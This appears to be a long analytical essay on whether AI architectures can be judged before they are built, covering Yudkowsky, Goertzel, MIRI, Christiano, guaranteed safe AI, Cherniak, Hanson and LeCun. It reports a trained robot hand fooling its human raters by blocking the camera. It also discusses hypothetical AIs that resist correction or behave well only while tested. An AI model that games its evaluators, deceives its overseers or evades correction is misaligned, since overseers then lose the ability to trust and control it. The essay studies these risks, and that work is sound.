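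The same paper suggests another possible explanation, which is that algorithms have helped mostly at large scale because researchers expected more computing power every year and looked for ideas that would use it. If computing power stopped growing, they might look for improvements that work on small models, and automated researchers could test many of those with little computing power. Past data cannot show which explanation is right, because computing power was growing throughout the period that Gundlach and colleagues studied.

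## The case for understanding a design before running it

When the larger model that Zhao and colleagues were training collapsed, they lost some computing time and learned that HybridNorm was unreliable at that size. Building and testing works well because people can usually notice a failure like this one, look for the cause and try again. Some safety researchers think this will stop being true once an AI is much more capable than people, because the AI might prevent anyone from correcting it.

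Suppose each new system of this kind had a 1 per cent chance of a failure that nobody could undo. The chance of building 100 of them without such a failure would be $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 per cent. In ordinary engineering the risk falls as people learn from accidents, but nobody could learn from this one afterwards. People would have to learn enough beforehand, from theory or from weaker systems. The two sides argue mostly about how much is enough and whether people can learn it from weaker systems.

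### An architect who changed his mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of understanding first, began by designing minds. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), a chapter for a book that Goertzel was co-editing, described intelligence as a "supersystem" of specialised parts that depend on one another. Without a heart, a person's whole body stops working rather than becoming less efficient, and he thought much the same was true of a mind. He described his design at five levels: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation.

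Yudkowsky blamed many of AI's failures on "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would explain intelligence. Researchers tried one idea at a time and dropped it when it didn't explain everything. Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO, for example, could modify its own rules of thumb, but later projects hardly reused this ability. Yudkowsky thought a designer had an advantage over evolution, because a designer can plan several parts together, while evolution has to add parts that are useful straight away. If five parts of the eye depended on separate genes, each carried by a fifth of the population, only one person in 3,125 would have a complete eye. He expected a successful project to start with a complete but very stupid mind, which would then help to improve itself.

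Goertzel could have agreed with nearly all of this. Yudkowsky had also thought about safety, and *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set out an architecture for a benevolent AI. But in late 2002 he reviewed his 1997 proposals and concluded that, so far as they were coherent at all, they would have killed everyone.

He described this change of mind in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008). He had known for some time that making an AI friendly was a problem, but had made careful arguments for going ahead without complete knowledge. Later he saw that the quality of his arguments made no difference to the danger, just as excellent reasons for stepping on a piece of ground don't affect whether there is a landmine under it. He decided that he should not proceed until he knew it was safe.

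Yudkowsky also complained that AI researchers had no respect for anyone who said, "I'm not ready to write code." He said people either claimed to know how to build a general AI or worked on something narrower, and hardly anyone admitted that they wanted to build one, didn't know how, and were trying to find out. If he was right, there is reason to be wary of any list of "remaining engineering", because designers look worse when they admit to a gap than when they call it tuning.

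Shane Legg disagreed in a comment on the essay. Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, had proved a theorem that limits what a simple predictor can do. He understood Yudkowsky's plan as solving the safety problem first and building a powerful AI afterwards. He expected that anyone who tried this without a concrete design would "probably miss some important things". He also thought that solving the safety problem would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so whoever followed the plan would probably not be first.

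Another commenter replied that there is no point in arriving sooner unless the plan leads to a good outcome. This is a fair answer to Legg's worry about the race, but not to his worry about missing things, and the same commenter conceded that work on actual designs might provide a crucial insight. A third commenter thought the two steps could not be separated, because a single overflow error might turn the tiny value a system places on cheesecake into an enormous one. A proof of safety would therefore have to cover the code and the hardware, and anyone who had finished such a proof would already have built the AI.

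The rounding error that Rahimi and Recht described supports Legg's position, because the fault was in the implementation and a theory of safe minds would not have addressed it.

### Boxes with names on them

Yudkowsky's other essay from 2008, *Dreams of AI Design*, is about why paper designs seem convincing. He argued roughly as follows:

1. To build a mind, one has to explain mental abilities in terms of parts that have none.
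2. People cannot see how their own minds work, because the brain does nearly all of the work out of sight.
3. When they read a word such as "contemplative", they imagine being contemplative and use their own brain to predict what would happen.
4. A diagram with a box labelled "contemplation" therefore seems to explain something, but the reader is supplying the behaviour.
5. The machine has no such reader inside it, so nothing in the box will work until someone says what it calculates.

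Yudkowsky gave Bayes's theorem, search trees for chess and Judea Pearl's work on causes as examples of real explanations. Pearl described a case in which you hear that your burglar alarm has gone off and suspect a burglary. Then you learn that there has been a small earthquake, and you stop worrying. Everyone can reason this way, but a programmer could not work out how to make a machine do it from a box labelled "common sense" in a diagram.

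Pearl's method does. Suppose that on any day the chance of a burglary is 1 in 1,000, the chance of an earthquake is 2 in 1,000, and the two are independent. The alarm always rings for either and never for anything else. When it rings, the chance of a burglary is

$$P(\text{burglary}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{0.001}{0.001+0.002-0.000002}\approx 0.33.$$

Once you know about the earthquake, the alarm is no longer evidence of a burglary, because it would have rung anyway. The chance of a burglary falls back to 0.001. A computer can do this calculation without knowing what a burglar is.

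CogPrime does fairly well on this test, because PLN and MOSES are procedures that somebody can run. Goertzel's claim that the system's model of itself will emerge in the right surroundings does badly, since it is close to what Yudkowsky called an arrow labelled "emergence". The same test applies to Yudkowsky's own five levels, where "deliberation" is only a name until he explains what the machine does when it deliberates.

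Yudkowsky also made fun of people who build a large parallel neural network "just like the human brain" and are shocked when nothing much happens. Neural networks have achieved a great deal since then, and today's language models work even though their developers have no theory that reduces concepts or deliberation to calculation in the way Pearl did for causes. So a missing explanation is weak evidence that a design won't be intelligent. It is much stronger evidence that nobody can predict what the system will do, which matters most when someone claims the design is safe.

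### Goertzel's four premises

In 2008 the Singularity Institute helped fund OpenCog, and Goertzel held the title of director of research at the institute. Two years later the institute's supporters were telling him in comments on his blog that they hoped his project would fail, so that he didn't kill everybody. Goertzel (2010) replied in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. The "Scary Idea" was that anyone who builds an advanced AI without a provably safe design, or something very close to one, will probably end the human race. He complained that he had never seen a clear argument for this, so he put together one with four premises from what he had read and heard.

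**A mind chosen at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people.** Goertzel found this reasonably plausible. But engineers don't choose minds at random, so the argument also depends on the claim that designers without a deep understanding will do little better than chance.

Goertzel returned to the question in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), a written debate with Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director. Goertzel granted that a system could be intelligent by his own definition and still have the goal of reshaping every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse, but he felt that this was a stupid goal. Muehlhauser answered that it is stupid by our standards, and that a system with different goals has no reason to share those standards. In a more recent interview, Shapira's *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Goertzel said that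 a superintelligence might well converge on compassionate values even if it started off nasty, but that he had not quite managed to convince himself of this. He still needs an argument to support that hope.

**Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine that gets them slightly wrong may soon have no respect for them.** Goertzel, however, thought they were fairly robust, because they have changed throughout history and already take many forms. But all that variation occurred among people, who have similar brains and needs, so it tells us little about how far a machine could drift. The complexity of human values also doesn't show that every small error is fatal.

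**Once an AI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to improve itself very fast, and people will have little hope of stopping it.** Goertzel thought this "hard takeoff" was possible but could not estimate how likely. He considered it very unlikely before some system had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very bright person, and he expected progress up to that point to be gradual, which would leave time to study the early systems. The interview with Shapira covers a step from human-level AI to superintelligence within months. Months would be a short time to understand a new kind of mind and agree on what to do about it.

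A hard takeoff that does not start from a provably friendly design will very likely produce a system that does not respect people's right to exist. Goertzel had no strong opinion about the odds, which he thought depended on features of the AI that researchers would identify by experimenting with early systems.

Goertzel accepted that the conclusion makes sense if one accepts all four premises, but he insisted that showing something is possible is very different from showing it is likely. This counts against the Scary Idea as he stated it, but it is a weaker reason to go ahead, since a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone would be enough to stop most projects. He therefore also needed his argument that waiting would do harm. Many people die every day, other dangerous technologies are on their way, and he thought advanced AI might be the best hope of surviving them. He was more worried about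 nasty people misusing early systems than about a hard takeoff.

Goertzel proposed building simple general AIs, such as artificial toddlers, game characters and robot maids, and studying their ethics as well as their intelligence. Researchers would develop a theory from the results, and humanity could then decide whether to continue, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to keep watch over dangerous technology. So he also wanted people to understand the most powerful systems before building them. He thought experiments on weaker systems were the only way to gain that understanding, and that the experiments were safe enough to try.

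### Pointing a rocket at the Moon

MIRI illustrated its position in a fictional dialogue, *The Rocket Alignment Problem*. It is set in a world where people have aircraft but no theory of gravity, and still believe that the Sun goes round the Earth. Alfonso wants to reach the Moon by pointing a spaceplane at it and steering on the way. Beth, who works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, tells him that nobody knows how to aim a rocket at any place in the sky.

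Beth's institute is studying how to fire an ideal cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round Earth with no air. Alfonso objects that real rockets won't come out of cannons, which Beth already knows. She chose the problem because anyone who could plan a Moon landing would find it easy, and she is alarmed that nobody can solve it.

A cannonball fired horizontally near the ground falls about 4.9 metres in its first second. At 7.9 kilometres per second, the Earth's surface curves away from it by the same 4.9 metres, so it falls without getting any lower. This calculation clears up a confusion about what an orbit is, though it doesn't show an engineer how to build a rocket engine. MIRI hoped its simplified problems about ideal agents would clear up similar confusions about AI. *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* uses the same rocket analogy to argue that working out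 the course is a separate task from choosing a destination and leaving the ground safely, and that it may need its own body of theory.

Beth wants a description of a simplified rocket that is definite enough for someone to find a mistake in it, which is a good standard for any paper design. She doesn't ask for a proof that a real rocket will arrive. When she explains to designers with enormous flowcharts why their rockets might miss, they reply that theirs won't, and nobody can prove them wrong because the flowcharts are too vague.

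Beth's estimates of success are harder to accept. She gives an idea that only seems like it might work roughly zero chance, and one that seems extremely solid about an 85 per cent chance. Those odds may be about right for reaching the Moon. But most of the Transformer changes that worked had no solid theory behind them, and her rule, applied to capability, would have ruled out most of modern AI.

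The dialogue also doesn't defend its most important claim. When Alfonso says they will steer back if they go off course, Beth replies that steering fins may stop working once the rocket is high enough. He asks why, and she says they can go into that later. Without that claim, Alfonso's plan is ordinary engineering. Real rocket engineers had Newton's mechanics, but they also lost many rockets and learned from the failures. The analogy makes the position easy to understand, but it is not evidence that a misdirected AI would be impossible to correct.

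### What came of MIRI's research

One of MIRI's simplified problems was about whether an AI can trust a successor it builds. The AI acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and it wants to build an improved version of itself. It has to know that any action the successor proves safe really is safe. If both use the same axioms, the AI has to establish that whatever those axioms prove is true.

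A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 blocks this. A consistent system of the usual kind can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true" only when it can already prove $P$. The AI therefore cannot give the successor general approval. It can approve one with weaker axioms, but that successor would need an even weaker one, and so on. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the difficulty in 2013. As with Beth's cannonball, people should probably be able to solve this problem before they claim to understand a machine that rewrites itself. Today's systems, however, don't work by proving their actions safe.

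MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) named two newer theories as the institute's most interesting public work that year. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames drop the assumption that an agent has a fixed boundary with its environment. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism deals with an agent whose list of possible worlds may leave out the real one, as AIXI's does whenever it meets another AIXI.

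MIRI had put most of its effort into another, larger programme, which it started in 2017 to find new foundations for AI that would not depend on the usual way of training neural networks. It wanted systems whose thinking people could see and understand. In late 2019 the institute reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results, and a year later Nate Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope for it to continue it as their main work. Soares did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard or the theory was wrong. He also thought they were moving too slowly, given how soon human-level AI might arrive.

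MIRI kept most of this research private by default, so outsiders could not use it to help decide between his three explanations. They had a similar difficulty with Goertzel's unfinished design. In both cases a small group believed in an approach for years without any partial result that could have convinced others.

The failure does not refute Yudkowsky's argument, because people may still need to understand a superhuman AI before they run it, even if attempts to understand one have failed. But it does change what follows from the argument. In 2008 the argument was a reason to do research. By the end of 2025, MIRI was warning the public and had drafted an international agreement to halt the race to superintelligence. MIRI (2025) described technical research as its main focus only until about 2022, though it still supported a small amount. In Soares and Yudkowsky's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds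 It, Everyone Dies*, the prediction in the title applies to a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI.

### Working on the methods in use

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who worked at OpenAI and later founded the Alignment Research Center, argued in 2016 that researchers should take seriously the possibility that human-level AI would come from methods much like the existing ones, without any fundamental discovery about intelligence. In that case, the people working on new foundations would be making a safe version of a machine that nobody was going to build. Even if human-level AI did require new methods, much of the work on existing ones would probably still be useful, and researchers could test their ideas in the meantime.

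In 2017, Christiano, Legg and others trained a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 human comparisons. Nobody could write down exactly what makes a good backflip, so the researchers showed people pairs of short clips of the robot and asked which looked more like a backflip. A neural network learned to predict the answers, and the robot then trained to get high scores from that network. Developers later used the same basic method to make language models follow instructions.

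The tests also turned up a failure. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. A theorist could have predicted that a system trained on people's approval would learn to fool them, and Soares had described a similar problem with his diamond machine. But the experiment showed it happening in a real system, where researchers could work on a remedy. Legg thought people would miss this kind of thing without a concrete design.

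In 2022 Christiano stated the disagreement more exactly. He agreed with Yudkowsky that people would have to get things right on the first attempt where failure was irreversible, but he thought earlier experiments and failures could teach them something about it. Yudkowsky's side can reply that the robot hand was too weak to do anything except fool the camera. A system that understood its situation might behave well during the tests and differently once nobody could stop it. In that case, a long record of good behaviour would be much weaker evidence of safety than it seemed.

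Christiano's bet about methods has done well so far, since the strongest systems are trained neural networks. It is much less clear whether his methods will keep working on systems that are better than people at judging what people will approve of.

### Guaranteed safe AI

A different group of researchers wants guarantees of safety without first having to understand the AI. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others described a family of approaches with three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world. A safety specification says which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI satisfies the specification if the world model is right. The proof may instead show only that the probability of harm is below some limit.

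Take a warehouse robot that must not run into anyone. A neural network that nobody understands chooses its speed $v$, but a small guard program sits between the network and the wheels. The guard allows a speed only if the measured distance $d$ to the nearest person satisfies

$$d\ge vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}+e.$$

Here $t$ is the time the robot takes to react, $a$ is how hard it can brake, and $e$ is the largest error of the distance sensor. For example, if $t$ is 0.1 seconds, $a$ is 4 metres per second squared and $e$ is 0.1 metres, a robot moving at 2 metres per second travels 0.2 metres before it reacts and 0.5 metres while braking. Including the sensor error, it needs 0.8 metres. If the guard always slows the robot in time to keep this condition true, one can prove that the robot will never touch a person who is standing still.

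The proof covers every speed the network could choose, including ones that nobody would have tested. But the braking figure, the sensor's accuracy and the person standing still are assumptions. On a wet floor the robot might brake at only 1 metre per second squared. If it started to react at 0.8 metres, it would hit the person at about 1.7 metres per second, even though the proof was correct. The specification also doesn't cover other accidents, such as dropping a box on someone's foot.

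This method is attractive because the guard can be simple even when the network is complicated. Engineers already verify some software in a similar way. But the method is hard to extend from a robot to a general AI. A system that can write to people affects the world through them, and nobody has equations that predict what a person will do after reading a message. The world model would have to cover people, markets and computer networks, and the specification would have to define harm in all of them. Supporters answer that engineers can start with uses that are easier to model, such as controlling a power grid, allow for uncertainty in the world model, and have AI systems help write it. This seems reasonable for a power grid, but an AI that does everything people do would require a theory that is still missing, and the proposal is a plan for developing it.

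Goertzel made most of these objections in 2010. He pointed out that a proof about a computer applies to a mathematical object, while a real computer obeys laws of physics that scientists may revise. He thought "friendliness" was too vague and changeable to turn into an exact goal, and that people would have to convey it to an AI through experience. He also expected any general intelligence running on realistic computers to be partly unpredictable. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that he considered a possible route to provable safety, but it needed far too much computation to build. The verifier in the 2024 proposal partly avoids the problem of unpredictability, because it can check a plan without predicting how the AI will come up with one. Goertzel's objections about physics and friendliness still apply to the proposal.

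Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency began funding work on these tools in 2024, in a programme led by Dalrymple. As of October 2026, guaranteed safe AI is still a research programme, and the strongest language models have no such guarantee. Better automated provers help with the verifier but not with the world model.

### A safety case before training

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that safety cases should come before further frontier training. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The nuclear and railway industries have long used safety cases. The argument may include proofs, but it can also rely on test results, monitoring and physical barriers, so a safety case is a much weaker requirement than Yudkowsky's rule about knowing the ground is safe.

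It does adopt an important part of his position, that the developer should have to give reasons before the run, when there is still nothing to test. Many safety tests take place on a finished model, before its release. But a model that can act on computers may do harm during training, and a case for its release would come too late to prevent that.

Anyone arguing that a model is safe to train has to make claims about a model that does not exist yet. They could argue that it will be too weak to do serious harm, but scaling laws predict a model's loss much better than its abilities. They could instead argue that the computers it runs on will contain it whatever it can do, which depends on how well people understand the containment. Understanding the containment is easier than understanding the model, but it still has to hold against a system whose abilities nobody has measured.

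## Whether the missing details are only details

A design for a mind usually leaves some things open, and its critics and defenders disagree about how much that matters. A gap is only a detail if people can fill it without changing the architecture. Someone could find better scoring values for Shannon's chess program without redesigning it, but adding a method of learning might have changed the whole design. So a designer who says that only details remain is predicting that none of the gaps will require a change to the architecture.

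### Ten gaps at 90 per cent

Suppose an architecture has ten gaps, and the designer has a 90 per cent chance of filling each one. If the gaps are independent, the chance of filling all ten is

$$0.9^{10}\approx 0.35.$$

The ten parts also have to work together, and they form $\frac{10\times 9}{2}=45$ pairs. If each pair has a 99 per cent chance of working together, the chance of complete success falls to

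$$0.9^{10}\times 0.99^{45}\approx 0.22.$$

A designer with two independent ideas for each gap has a much better chance. Each gap then stays open only if both ideas fail, which has a 1 per cent chance of happening, so the chance of closing all ten gaps is $0.99^{10}$, or about 0.90. The table shows how much the answer depends on the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Chance that the architecture works as planned |
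|---|---|
| Ten gaps at 90 per cent | 35% |
| Ten gaps, with 45 pairs at 99 per cent | 22% |
| Twenty gaps, with 190 pairs at 99 per cent | 2% |
| Ten gaps, two independent ideas for each | 90% |
| Ten gaps, two ideas for each, but when one fails the other fails half the time | 60% |
| Ten gaps, two independent ideas for each, with 45 pairs at 99 per cent | 58% |

The most important question is whether the gaps are independent. If they aren't, ten gaps that each have a 90 per cent chance of being filled could have any chance from 0 to 90 per cent of all being filled. If they all depend on the same thing, such as whether the designer's theory of mind is right, they may succeed or fail together, and the overall chance is 90 per cent. The chance could be zero if the ten parts share a computer that is fast enough for only nine of them. Each part might get enough time in nine cases out of ten,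 but one would always go short.

The architecture's chance of working also cannot be higher than the chance of closing its hardest gap. If nine gaps are certain to close and the tenth has a 20 per cent chance, the architecture has at most a 20 per cent chance. Looking for the hardest gap is therefore more useful than counting gaps, especially as anyone can turn one gap into two by describing it in more detail.

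A designer can reduce the number of interactions by keeping the parts separate. If ten parts form a chain and each works directly only with its neighbours, nine pairs interact instead of 45, and the 22 per cent rises to 32. Goertzel cannot use this remedy freely, because cognitive synergy requires the parts to help one another.

These figures measure whether the architecture survives, not whether the project succeeds, since people who can't fill a gap may change the design and carry on. A low figure casts doubt on the claim that only engineering remains, but doesn't justify giving up the research.

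### A program the size of a mind

In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* (1988), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak estimated how big a program for the whole human mind would be. He allowed 100,000 items for words and concepts, 100,000 for general facts, 100,000 for goals and 600,000 for patterns of perception and movement. He added more than two million personal memories, assuming that a person lives 70 years, or about 36 million minutes, spends a third of them in dreamless sleep, learns something in each of the others and forgets nine tenths of what they learn. The total came to about three million items, though Cherniak thought the true figure might be anywhere from one to ten million.

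Ten million items with 100 statements of code each would make a program of a billion statements. Cherniak cited studies that found about one bug per 100 statements, even in properly tested software. At that rate, the program would contain ten million bugs. Fixing them would introduce more, because corrections tend to have a higher error rate than the original code.

Bugs in such a program would also spread. A person's beliefs depend on one another, so one mistake can affect conclusions elsewhere. Nobody could check all the combinations. A truth table for checking whether 140 independent beliefs are consistent has $2^{140}$ lines, or about $10^{42}$. Cherniak imagined a computer that checks each line in the time light takes to cross a proton. It would still be unfinished if it had started at the big bang.

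People avoid such calculations by using rough shortcuts that are right often enough. But a programmer who copies the shortcuts no longer has a clear definition of a bug, since a wrong answer may be acceptable if it comes from a method that saves time. To decide which errors are acceptable, someone has to say which situations matter and how often they occur, and that depends on what people want from the system.

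Cherniak's estimate is strongest as an objection to designs in which people write out the contents of a mind. But he also calculated that the human genome has room for only 10,000 to 30,000 typed pages of instructions for building a brain, a tiny fraction of the length of his program for an adult mind. A designer might therefore leave the contents to learning, as Sutton recommended. Developers of language models do this, and nobody debugs a model's billions of learned numbers one by one.

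Cherniak acknowledged that a much simpler program might produce the full range of human-level behaviour, and that he had not proved that a program for the human mind was impossible to construct. He concluded that people could not establish that they had the right program. Today's language models are evidence for this, because developers can build them but cannot verify what they will do. His argument, like Yudkowsky's complaint about labelled boxes, therefore counts mainly against claims of safety.

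Jobst Landgrebe and Smith make a stronger claim in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, that human-level AI is impossible. They argue that human intelligence is an ability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that runs on a computer. But even if nobody can model the brain well enough, an AI need not be a model of the brain. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess without imitating the way he thought.

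### When a small change makes a large difference

Richard Loosemore made a different objection in 2006, in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*. He thought AI designers started from what intelligent behaviour ought to be like, such as reasoning with probabilities, and then assumed that the underlying mechanisms must work the same way. In many systems of interacting parts, the behaviour of the whole does not resemble the rules the parts follow. For example, a flock of birds can turn as one, although no bird has a rule for turning the flock.

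Loosemore developed this point in a mailing-list exchange with Goertzel, which James Ratcliff quoted in a reply. Suppose a system stores the belief "I like cats" with a truth value of 0.9, much as Goertzel's designs do. Loosemore asked what would happen if the machinery for updating such numbers broke down as the system grew. Perhaps the only systems that work contain no truth values. An observer might still calculate a truth value from the activity of many connected symbols, as a physicist can calculate temperature from the motion of molecules.

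Goertzel agreed that people could not tune all the settings of such a complex system from outside, but he thought a well-designed system could tune itself. The part that did the tuning would also need tuning, and he suggested that a slightly simpler part might be able to tune each complex part. He admitted that this was only a conceptual argument, but pointed out that Loosemore had no proof either.

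Loosemore answered that tuning could never lead a system to discard its truth values and rebuild itself on another principle. This is right, because tuning can only find the best version of an existing architecture and cannot repair a wrong one. But Loosemore had not shown that truth values were wrong. Ratcliff thought both kinds of system would need tuning, and that nobody had yet shown that either would work or fail at full size.

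Goertzel and Loosemore partly agreed in 2011. Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, described general intelligence as "tricky", meaning that it may depend sensitively on how someone builds the system. In the comments, Loosemore reasoned that engineers can improve a system gradually if small changes in its behaviour correspond to small changes in its mechanism. He feared that in many cases slightly better behaviour would require a completely different mechanism, which engineers might never find. Goertzel expected difficulties like this too, even inside single modules, but he thought careful analysis could find designs that worked.

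A single line of mathematics can behave in both ways. Start with a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replace it with

$$rx(1-x).$$

When $r$ is 3.2, the result almost always settles into alternating between about 0.51 and 0.80. Raising $r$ to 3.3 only moves these values to about 0.48 and 0.82. When $r$ is 3.82, the results never settle into a repeating pattern, but at 3.83 they repeat in a cycle of three. So a change of 0.01 in $r$ can matter far more than a change of 0.1 elsewhere. Despite this sensitivity, mathematicians can calculate that the cycle of three first appears at exactly $1+\sqrt{8}$, or about 3.828, but nobody can do the same kind of calculation for a mind.

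Loosemore wanted to stay close to the human brain because evolution had already found a region of designs where gradual improvement was possible. The history of language models is evidence that this isn't necessary. A Transformer is not much like a brain, but most changes researchers have tested on it made only a small difference, though a few ruined it. Engineers seem to have found another region where gradual improvement is possible, and they found it by experiment, as Loosemore would probably have expected.

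### A few deep insights or a mass of small ones

Robin Hanson, an economist who had worked in AI research, debated Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, mainly about whether one AI project could suddenly overtake the rest of the world. The answer depended partly on what intelligence consists of.

Hanson thought that a mind is mostly a large collection of useful tools and knowledge. Economic growth comes mainly from many small innovations, and he expected AI progress to look similar. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights into architecture would matter much more. He pointed out that humans and chimpanzees have brains of broadly similar design and separated only a few million years ago, yet only humans have been to the Moon. He concluded that some fairly small change must have had an enormous effect. Hanson attributed much of the human advantage to culture, which allowed people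 to accumulate discoveries across generations.

This dispute affects how to estimate the risk from gaps in a design. Multiplying ten probabilities gives the chance of success only if any open gap makes the system fail, which is a reasonable assumption if intelligence needs ten deep insights. But suppose it needs 1,000 small tools that contribute equally, so that no single gap is serious, and designers have an independent 90 per cent chance of getting each one right. They would almost certainly end up with between 870 and 930 working tools, and the system would have roughly nine tenths of its intended ability.

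Hanson's view still counts against a paper design, because a description of the architecture would contain only a small part of what the system needs. Yudkowsky's view is more favorable to a designer who already has all the insights, but a designer who lacks one may not know that it exists. For Goertzel to be right, the important insights must be few enough to write down, and he must have them.

In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any human by playing against itself for a few days, starting with only the rules. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a simple architecture can replace much accumulated knowledge. Hanson replied that a large gain on one narrow task is weak evidence of gains across the whole range of human tasks.

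Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the measured gain in language models' efficiency to two changes, which fits Yudkowsky's view. But a language model also needs an enormous amount of human writing, and much of its usefulness comes from what it learns from that writing, which fits Hanson's view.

### Designs that people judged correctly in advance

Charles Babbage designed his Difference Engine No. 2 in the late 1840s but never built it. The Science Museum in London finished the calculating section from his drawings in 1991, and it worked. The engineers had to correct some mistakes in the drawings but did not have to change the principle.

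Babbage's engine calculates tables by addition alone. For example, the squares 1, 4 and 9 differ by 3 and 5, which differ by 2. Adding 2 to 5 gives the next difference, 7, and adding 7 to 9 gives the next square, 16. The engine does the same thing with seven levels of differences and 31-digit numbers. Babbage knew exactly what the machine had to produce and why repeated addition would produce it. He still needed thousands of metal parts made accurately enough, which was hard and expensive but did not require a new idea.

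Babbage had already failed to finish an earlier difference engine, despite generous government support. Goertzel could fairly cite this case, since Babbage's failure to complete his machines didn't mean his designs were wrong.

Shannon's theorem about noisy communication, published in 1948, is a case where the missing part was a research problem. Suppose a channel reverses each bit with probability $p$. Shannon proved that a sender can make errors as rare as desired at any rate below

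$$C=1+p\log_2 p+(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

message bits per transmitted bit. If the channel reverses 11 per cent of the bits, $C$ is almost exactly one half, so slightly more than two transmitted bits for each bit of the message are enough.

Shannon proved that good codes exist by showing that codes chosen at random do well on average. His proof gave no practical way to decode them. A receiver who compared a block of 1,000 bits with every possible message would have to check about $2^{500}$ of them. Practical codes that came close to Shannon's limit appeared in 1993, when Claude Berrou and his colleagues presented turbo codes. Robert Gallager had invented another suitable family in the early 1960s, but computers were too slow to make much use of it, and most engineers forgot about it.

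Shannon was right about what was possible, but engineers took 45 years to come near it. They could measure exactly how far each new code fell short of his limit, whereas someone trying to build a mind has no such measure.

The seL4 kernel is a newer example. A kernel is the central program of an operating system and controls what other programs can do with the computer. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a proof that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what their specification requires. The proof took about 20 person-years. In 1988 Cherniak quoted the computer scientist David Parnas, who had seen such proofs only for programs well under 500 lines, so the seL4 proof was a great advance. But a program of a billion statements would be more than 100,000 times as long as seL4.

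The seL4 proof is evidence that people can know how a program will behave in situations they have never tested, although it assumed, among other things, that the hardware worked correctly. It doesn't show that people can judge an architecture before anyone implements it, because the proof needed the finished code.

In all three cases, people could say precisely what counted as success. They also had a theory that connected the parts to the result: the arithmetic of differences for Babbage, probability for Shannon, and formal logic for seL4. And they could describe the conditions the result depended on, such as accurate gears, a known error rate or working hardware.

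Some of this carries over to AI. Computers are very reliable, and designers can prove useful things about individual parts, such as a search procedure. But nobody has an exact specification of human-level ability, and the system has to deal with situations nobody has described in advance. Most seriously, designers have no theory for predicting what the parts will do together. Scaling laws partly make up for this in language models, but only because developers can train smaller models first.

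### LeCun's seven open questions

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun described an architecture for a machine that learns about the world largely by watching it. He also listed what was missing from the design, so readers can check whether those gaps have since been filled.

His architecture has six modules. If a robot has to pick up a cup, the perception module estimates where everything is. The actor proposes some movements, and the world model predicts their results. The cost module scores how bad each predicted situation is, based partly on built-in drives and partly on learned estimates of future trouble. The actor then changes its proposal to lower the score. A short-term memory keeps track of past and predicted situations. A configurator sets up the other modules for the task and chooses subgoals.

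The world model is a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It predicts a summary of what will happen instead of every pixel of a future image. When a tree moves in the wind, for example, the model doesn't have to predict each leaf. In a hierarchical JEPA, a lower level predicts the near future in detail and a higher level predicts further ahead in less detail. Training has to prevent collapse, in which the model gives every scene the same summary, so its predictions are always correct but contain no information about the scene.

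In his paper, LeCun begins the section on what was missing by asking whether anyone could build a hierarchical JEPA and train it from video. In one step towards this, *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports tests of planning at two timescales on a real robot arm. The robot received a picture of the goal and had to pick up an object and put it in the right place. This is hard for a simple planner because the arm first has to move away from its final position. Planning at a single level failed in all 50 trials with a cup and all 50 with a box, while planning at two levels succeeded in 70 per cent of the cup trials and 60 per cent of the box trials. On tasks with drawers, success rose from 30 to 70 per cent.

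These improvements are large, and the low-level model was the same. A rival system that takes instructions in words and had far more training data achieved 68 per cent with the cup and 36 per cent with the box. The comparison is imperfect because the two kinds of system received their goals in different forms.

In that experiment both levels used the same kind of summary, whereas LeCun wanted higher levels to have more abstract ones. Zhang, Terver and colleagues, including LeCun, trained such a hierarchy in *H-JEPA* (2026). In a simulated maze, a four-legged robot reached its goal in 18 per cent of trials with one level and 73 per cent with three. Three levels that shared the same summaries did only a little over half as well as H-JEPA, so the abstract summaries seem to have helped. The abstract summaries kept the robot's position and lost most of the detail about its legs, which is close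 to what LeCun had hoped for.

This did not happen everywhere. In tasks where a robot moved objects, nothing changed much faster than anything else, and the higher levels discarded little. Adding a fourth level in the maze reduced success to 63 per cent. In a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block, two levels did at least as well as one, but three did badly. Zhang and colleagues think this was probably because the recordings were short, which left the three-level model with only 58 per cent of the training examples that the single-level model had.

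Zhang and colleagues also met a problem that isn't on LeCun's list. When they used recordings of real robots in many different rooms, the model learned to recognise the room instead of the robot, because the room stays the same during a recording and is easy to predict. Performance fell to zero. They fixed this by also training the model to work out the robot's action from the situations before and after it. They judged the resulting plans by comparing them with the paths that human operators had taken, and have not yet tried the complete method on a physical robot.

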